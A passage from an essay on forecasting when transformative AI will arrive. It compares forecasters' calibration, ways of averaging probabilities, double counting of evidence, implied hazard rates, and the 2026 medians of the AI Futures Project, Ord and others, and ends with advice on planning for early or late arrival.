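
Research automation falls between these cases. It has progressed more slowly than *AI 2027* described, but nobody has measured it well enough to say by how much, and the scenario's main claims about it concern 2027.

### Whether forecasters' ranges contained the outcomes

Most of these surveys published medians without the ranges around them, so only a few forecasts can test the uncertainty claim directly. The most useful are from the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave an olympiad gold medal by 2025 a 2.3% chance and specialists gave it 8.6%. An 80% interval starts at the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 10% chance, so the medal, won in 2025, came before both groups' intervals began, though only just before the specialists'.

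The benchmark questions can be read the same way if the published figures are the chances of a score at least as high as the one AI reached. On that reading, two of the three scores were above the superforecasters' 80% intervals, and none were above the specialists'. An 80% interval should miss the outcome about one time in five. Over all four questions, the superforecasters' intervals missed three times and the specialists' missed once.

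Four related questions are too few to establish a general rule, and forecasters are sometimes better calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasts on four platforms, in which events happened about as often as the forecast probabilities implied. However, the researchers found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

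Still, the olympiad error is about as large as the older research on overconfidence would suggest. In that research, people's 90% ranges for ordinary facts were about a third as wide as they should have been. The superforecasters gave the gold medal a 2.3% chance of coming as early as it did, which on a bell curve is two standard deviations before their median. If they had kept the same median but made their forecast three times as wide, the medal would have been only two thirds of a standard deviation early, and they would have given it a 25% chance.

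The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. Treating those figures as points on a bell curve and tripling its width would raise them to 22% and 33%. This correction makes sense only if forecasters are as overconfident about AGI as they were about mathematics contests, and the questions scored so far cannot show whether they are.

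## Putting the two claims into one probability

The two claims conflict when a forecaster's median arrival date for transformative AI falls after the deadline, because the uncertainty claim then raises the chance that it arrives in time and the track-record claim lowers it. If the median falls before the deadline, both claims lower that chance.

Even close colleagues can differ on whether the two claims conflict. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. An automated coder here is AI so useful that a company building AGI would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. If the deadline is April 2029, three years after the update, deferring to the record of failed predictions would lower both forecasters' probability of arrival by then. Widening the forecasts around their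 medians would lower Kokotajlo's probability, because his median falls before the deadline, but raise Lifland's, because his falls after it, so the claims conflict only for Lifland.

The two claims don't conflict for a forecaster who is very sure that transformative AI is far off. A lognormal forecast with a median of 12 years and a σ of 0.5 implies a 0.3% chance that it arrives within three years. The illustrative base rate for such predictions, from 30 failures and no successes, was about 3%. If she trusts that base rate, she should raise her probability tenfold. The record is a reason to lower her probability only if she has already widened her forecast enough to put that probability above 3%.

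### Averaging 10% and 3%

Ord's wide forecast gives transformative AI a 10% chance within three years, and the illustrative record gives 3%. The simple average is 6.5%. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9 (0.111), and a 3% chance is odds of 3 to 97 (0.031). Their geometric mean is 0.0586, which converts back to a probability of 5.5%.

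Epoch AI used both methods in its review of published timelines. It took plain averages of models because each model starts from different assumptions. If a reader thinks one of several sets of assumptions is right but doesn't know which, the overall probability is the sum of each model's probability times the chance that its assumptions are right. For people's overall judgements, Epoch AI took the geometric mean of the odds, which it considers the best practice for combining what different forecasters know.

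Neither method quite fits here, because Ord's 10% is an overall judgement and the 3% comes from a very simple model. The plain average is easier to interpret. It suits a reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that past predictions of upheaval are a good guide to AI, and who would otherwise accept Ord's figure. If she puts that chance at only 20%, her answer is 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 10%, or 8.6%.

The choice of method matters more when one of the figures is extreme. If a sceptic said 0.01% instead of 3%, the plain average with 10% would be 5%, but the geometric method would give 0.3%. With equal weights, a sceptic can at most halve Ord's figure in a plain average, but he can bring a geometric average as close to zero as he likes, so a reader who uses it needs to be sure that the sceptic's confidence is well founded.

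Both methods also give an answer between the two figures, which may be wrong if the figures rest on different evidence. The 3% doesn't take into account how good AI systems have become. If evidence from AI has a likelihood ratio of 3, updating on it raises the 3% to 8.5%. A ratio of 11 raises it to 25%, well above both original figures.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Averaging can count the record twice, because a forecaster may have already taken it into account. Suppose her model of AI progress gives 17%. She averages that with 3% to account for the record and publishes 10%. A reader who then averages her 10% with 3% gets 6.5%. The record now has 75% of the weight and the model 25%, though both people meant to weight them equally.

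Something like this has probably happened to many published forecasts. Alexander leaves some probability for late dates partly because of the outside view. Ord widened his forecast because experts disagreed, and the failures of the 1960s presumably influence some of the experts who expect a late arrival.

Lifland used to make such a correction himself. In 2021, when his median for AGI was about 2060, he used the rule of thumb that people who work on AI and AI safety are biased or selected towards early dates, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). A year later he moved his median to about 2050, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's scores on mathematics and general-knowledge tests. By April 2025 it was 2031. Nobody yet knows which date was closest, but a reader who corrected his 2021 forecast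 for AI researchers' tendency towards early dates would have repeated a correction he had already made.

The same failed forecast can also support both claims. Simon's missed deadline is evidence that long-range forecasts have large errors, which is a reason for wide uncertainty, and that bold predictions fail, which is a reason for a low near-term probability. Using it for both is legitimate as long as the reader doesn't count them as two independent findings.

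Forecasters can avoid double counting more easily if they use the record once, as a prior, and then add only evidence that the record leaves out. Each piece of that evidence needs its own likelihood ratio, so anyone who disagrees can point to the ratio that seems too high.

### What a low figure implies for later years

A near-term probability also has implications for later dates. Suppose a sceptic gives transformative AI a 3% chance of arriving in each three-year period, if it hasn't already arrived. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after n periods is 0.97ⁿ, which falls to 50% after about 22.8 periods. His median arrival date is therefore about 68 years away, and he gives it only a 26% chance of arriving within 30 years.

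That is a consistent view, but many people who doubt that transformative AI will arrive in the next three years still expect it within a decade or two. If their median is 12 years away, the probability that they deny to the first three years has to go into the following nine. The table shows the average hazard rate that this requires:

| Chance in the first 3 years | Yearly hazard, years 1–3 | Yearly hazard, years 4–12 |
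|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| 6.5% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| 16% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

In the first row, the chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived is 97% after three years and 50% after twelve. The ratio 0.50/0.97 is 0.515, and its ninth root is 0.929, so in each of the last nine years, transformative AI has about a 7.1% chance of arriving if it hasn't already. This hazard rate is about seven times the rate in the first three years. The last row shows that a constant hazard rate would give 16% for the first three years, so even Ord's 10% implies that the hazard rate rises over time.

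The record of failed predictions can't explain a sevenfold jump in probability. In 2029 people will presumably still be predicting an upheaval within three years, and the base rate for their predictions will be about the same as it is today. To justify the jump, the sceptic needs an inside-view reason why the next three years differ from the nine after them.

Limitations of present AI could be reasons of this kind. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo considers two especially plausible. AI may be unable to keep learning on the job as people do, and it may need far more data than people to learn the same thing. If a sceptic expected these problems to last at least three years and then be solved, he could consistently combine 3% with a median of 12 years. He could also do so if he expected a shortage of chips or electricity that would end around 2030. But his low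 figure would then depend on a forecast about engineering or supply, which someone else can check, as well as on the record.

He could instead apply the discount once and let the median move. If he removes seven percentage points from the first three years of the wide lognormal forecast and spreads them over all later outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, the median moves from 12 years to about 13. The hazard rate still jumps after the third year, from about 1% a year to about 6%. A large cut in the near-term probability therefore hardly changes the rest of the forecast, so someone who thinks transformative AI is likely by 2040 can't use the poor record of predicting extraordinary events to dismiss that possibility.

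### A discount that never runs out

A discount for past failed predictions can become impossible for new evidence to overturn if a reader reapplies it every year. Suppose she starts with a 3% chance that transformative AI will arrive within three years, and each year's news multiplies the odds of arrival in the following three years by 1.3. After ten years, her odds should have grown about fourteenfold, to a probability of 30%. If she instead resets her probability to 3% each year because forecasters have always predicted such things, it will still be 3% in the year before transformative AI arrives.

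She would be right to reset it if the news told her nothing, as with lottery numbers. Another year without an upheaval adds to the record, but only slightly. After 31 failures instead of 30, Laplace's rule gives 1 in 33 instead of 1 in 32. The mistake is to let that small change cancel a year of evidence about AI.

People who expect transformative AI soon can make the opposite mistake by always saying it is three years away and treating each missed date as a short delay. They should lose some confidence in their model with each miss, so both they and the sceptics need to write down their estimates and keep the old ones.

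### How two forecasters adjust their own model

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published a model's output and their reasons for departing from it. Their AI Futures Model extends the trend in the length of programming tasks AI systems can complete, allowing for changes in computing power, the number of researchers, and AI speeding up its own development. In December 2025, using Lifland's estimates for the inputs, the model's median date for an automated coder was late 2030.

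Lifland moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly because he thinks the model probably has flaws he doesn't know about. He also thought a shortage of training data could slow progress in ways the model left out. He had made the same kind of adjustment to the team's earlier model, giving 2030 for a somewhat stronger milestone when the model gave December 2028. He now thinks his date looks better than that model's. He allowed less for unknown flaws this time because the new model had been tested more.

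His final distribution gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The adjustment moved the model's median about a year and a half later and its 90% date 23 years later, from 2062.

Good evidence supports his worry about hidden flaws. With typical inputs, the old model predicted the stronger milestone for January 2027. The new model, published less than nine months later, predicted it for December 2031, a difference of almost five years. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, partly because the old model contained a bug and ignored diminishing returns. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need. Updated estimates of other inputs added the remaining year. Most of the change therefore came from repairs to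 the model rather than from new events.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median but spread his probability further in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026, without defining an exact milestone, and a 6% chance that AGI still wouldn't exist in 2050. His reasons for expecting earlier and later dates partly cancelled out. He intuitively expected automated coding within five years, and he had private information that pointed to an earlier date. But he was nervous about relying on a single trend, and he wanted to err on the side of caution, which for him meant later dates.

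These adjustments are closer to the uncertainty claim than to the track-record claim. Both men treated their model as one of a class of models that tend to contain mistakes, and neither started from a base rate for extraordinary events. Kokotajlo thinks questions such as whether AGI is possible, and whether serious experts believe in it, should come before any detailed model. He considered them and concluded that AGI within ten years was a serious possibility. The model doesn't resolve a sceptic's objection that the track record should have counted for more at that stage.

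Unknown errors don't always point to later dates, either. In January 2026, Lifland's median date for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was about a year and a half earlier than the model's. He thought the model's progress after automated coding was too slow because it left out automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also had a reason for moving the nearer milestone later.

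### What changed during 2026

By April 2026 both men had moved their dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030. Newly tested models had continued the fast trend in task length. Kokotajlo now thought the length doubled every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and Lifland thought it doubled every 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, and he cut the task length he considered necessary for an automated coder from three years to one.

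The AI Futures Project gave some weight to the researchers at AI companies who were still predicting early automation. It reasoned that if nobody at those companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then, so their predictions must be some evidence that one will. The project kept the weight small because many other researchers expect later dates.

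A later update in 2026 estimated the date in three ways, using task length, company revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. For the speed-up method, Kokotajlo's typical estimates are that AI doubles programmers' speed today, a gain of 1, and that an automated coder would multiply it by 20, a gain of 19. If the gain doubles every five months, getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from a speed-up of 1.04 times, a gain of 0.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, takes 8.9 doublings, or 44 months.

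All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because the same people chose the inputs and all three methods share assumptions about growth in computing power. The AI Futures Project accepts that its members may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple version before he set his inputs for the full one.

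The other two forecasters still adjusted the model's results. Lifland again moved the date later to allow for unknown errors, but by less than before. Brendan Halstead, a third member of the team, thought the model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he lowered these to 60% and 80%.

The same update made explicit that the forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out the chance that governments or companies slow it down. A reader who saw a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out an automated coder before 2030 would lower Halstead's 60% to 45%. Anyone comparing these forecasts with a historical record should make that correction first, because past predictions failed for political and commercial reasons as well as technical ones.

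More evidence should narrow a forecast on average, but it doesn't always. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that if another year of data pointed to an earlier or unchanged date, its members would probably become slightly more confident. If the data pointed to a later date, they might become less confident, because the probability would spread over more years and they expect computing power to grow more slowly in those later years. A forecaster who learns that progress has been disappointing may therefore need to both move her median later and widen her forecast.

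### Inside-view and outside-view models side by side

Epoch AI's review of timelines from the early 2020s shows how much depends on the weight given to each kind of model. It covered five models, and eight members of staff rated how far they trusted each one. The table gives the probability of transformative AI or AGI, depending on the model, and the average weight:

| Model | Type | By 2030 | By 2050 | Median | Weight |
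|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Inside view | 8% | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | Outside view | 6% | 11% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Major changes in economic growth | Outside view | 3% | 8% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Rate of important discoveries in AI | Outside view | 4% | 8% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Computer simulation of a human brain | Inside view | 1% | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |

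Applying the weights directly to these figures gives 6% by 2030 and 29% by 2050. Epoch AI, which first fitted a smooth curve to each forecast, got 8% and 27%, with a median of 2089.

The staff disagreed a lot about the weights. One gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83, while another gave them 0.14 and put most of the weight on the outside-view models. Using their own weights, the first would get a probability of about 41% by 2050 and the second about 16%. By 2030, they would get about 7% and 5%.

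Forecasts based on people's overall judgement gave much earlier dates for transformative AI than most of the models did. Epoch AI's weighted average of five such forecasts gave a 25% chance by 2030 and a median of 2045. One of the five came from Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, which had recently moved to earlier dates largely because its members had switched from outside-view to inside-view models. Epoch AI suspected that most of the judgements relied on recent progress in machine learning, but could not tell whether the forecasters had rejected the outside-view models or only put different numbers into them.

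The same model can give very different dates depending on its inputs. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* tested a later model from Epoch AI, which estimates how much computation transformative AI would need and when someone could afford it. The median date was 2036 with Epoch's own inputs, which extended historical trends. It was 2052 with inputs from the specialists in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, and 2065 with inputs from the superforecasters. Those two groups later turned out to have underestimated AI's benchmark scores, which is some reason to prefer the earlier dates, though they weren't estimating benchmark scores here.

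### Where the medians stood in 2026

Forecasts from 2026 still cover more than two decades, partly because they refer to different milestones:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo, April | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2029 |
| Lifland, April | The same | About mid-2033 |
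| Alexander, June | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Ord, March | AI that could take over and doubles the rate of progress | 2038 |
| Superforecasters, April–May | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts, April–May | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which counts a system as AGI only if it is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates also assume that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree it existed before 2100, so the panel's figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 rather than 50%.

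For a deadline of late 2029, the two claims conflict for everyone in the table except Kokotajlo, whose medians for both milestones fall before then. Averaging all eight medians would give a date in the 2030s that doesn't refer to any particular event.

### Planning for early and late arrival

The figures for the next three years range from 3% to 10%, so a planner should expect to have more time than that but still prepare for an early arrival. In his essay on broad timelines, Ord recommends hedging, which means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little of this, but he suspects that people who already work on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early arrival.

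Ord also wants some people to prepare for transformative AI arriving late. If it arrives in 2035, different companies may lead the field, and the technology may have changed as much as it did in the nine years before his essay, when large language models first appeared. American limits on chip exports might have backfired by giving China 13 years to build its own chip industry. Plans tailored to today's companies and politicians would be less useful, while a new research field or organisation would have had time to grow. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives early.

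Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He also argued that each hour of work matters more if AI arrives early, because fewer people are working on the problem, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. Taking other experts' views into account widens his forecast a little and makes his median later, but it also raises his probability of a very early arrival.

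His argument about leverage depends on the probability, so the choice between the wide forecast and the record can change what a person should work on. Suppose someone has to choose between work that helps only if transformative AI arrives within three years and work that helps only if it arrives later. If the probability of arrival within three years is 10%, the early work is better if it would do more than nine times as much good when needed. At 6.5% it has to do more than 14 times as much, and at 3% more than 32 times.

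In practice, much work is useful whether AI arrives early or late, and Greenblatt expects work aimed at an early arrival to keep more of its value in a late one than the reverse. If such work were half as useful in a late arrival as work specialised for it, all three thresholds would fall by half. The counterargument he finds most persuasive is that people may have more influence if AI arrives late, when the aim is to make a good future better rather than to prevent a disaster. He doesn't think this is true, but says he is very uncertain.

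### When a named year passes

Planning for an early arrival usually involves warning people about it, and naming a year in the warning can backfire. Ord expects that many people will write off the whole subject if 2027 passes without an upheaval, because they know the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. He says that academics may give a year as a median, but the public takes it as the date after which they can complain.

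The title of *AI 2027* suggests more confidence in that year than Kokotajlo and his co-authors had. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when they started the first draft in January 2024, but he had moved it to 2028 before publication in April 2025, and Lifland's was 2031. In the announcement on Astral Codex Ten, the answer to whether they really expected things to move so fast was "Sort of no". A co-author later explained that changing the date in a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work, and that the others found 2027 plausible enough.

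The AI Futures Project complained that newspapers including *The Guardian* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several articles also compared the old mode with a new median and presented the whole gap as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of more than two years in nine months, but the headlines made it look longer. The organisation admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

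The misreading also affects what people will learn if 2027 is uneventful. Suppose a reader is undecided between a forecaster who gave a 40% chance of AGI by the end of that year and a sceptic who gave 3%. If AGI doesn't arrive, the chance that the forecaster had the better figure falls from 50% to 38%. If the reader mistakenly believes the forecaster said 90%, it falls to 9%, and most of that drop comes from the mistake.

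Naming a later year would have delayed the problem but hidden a chance that the authors thought people should prepare for. Ord suggests telling the public that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is accurate and easy to understand, but no outcome could prove the forecasters wrong for not ruling out an early date. A reader of his essay suggests publishing the dates by which the probability reaches 25%, 50% and 75%, much as American universities publish those percentiles for admitted students' test scores. Lifland's December 2025 forecast took a similar form. It included a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, so if none exists by then, he can point out that he thought this 90% likely.
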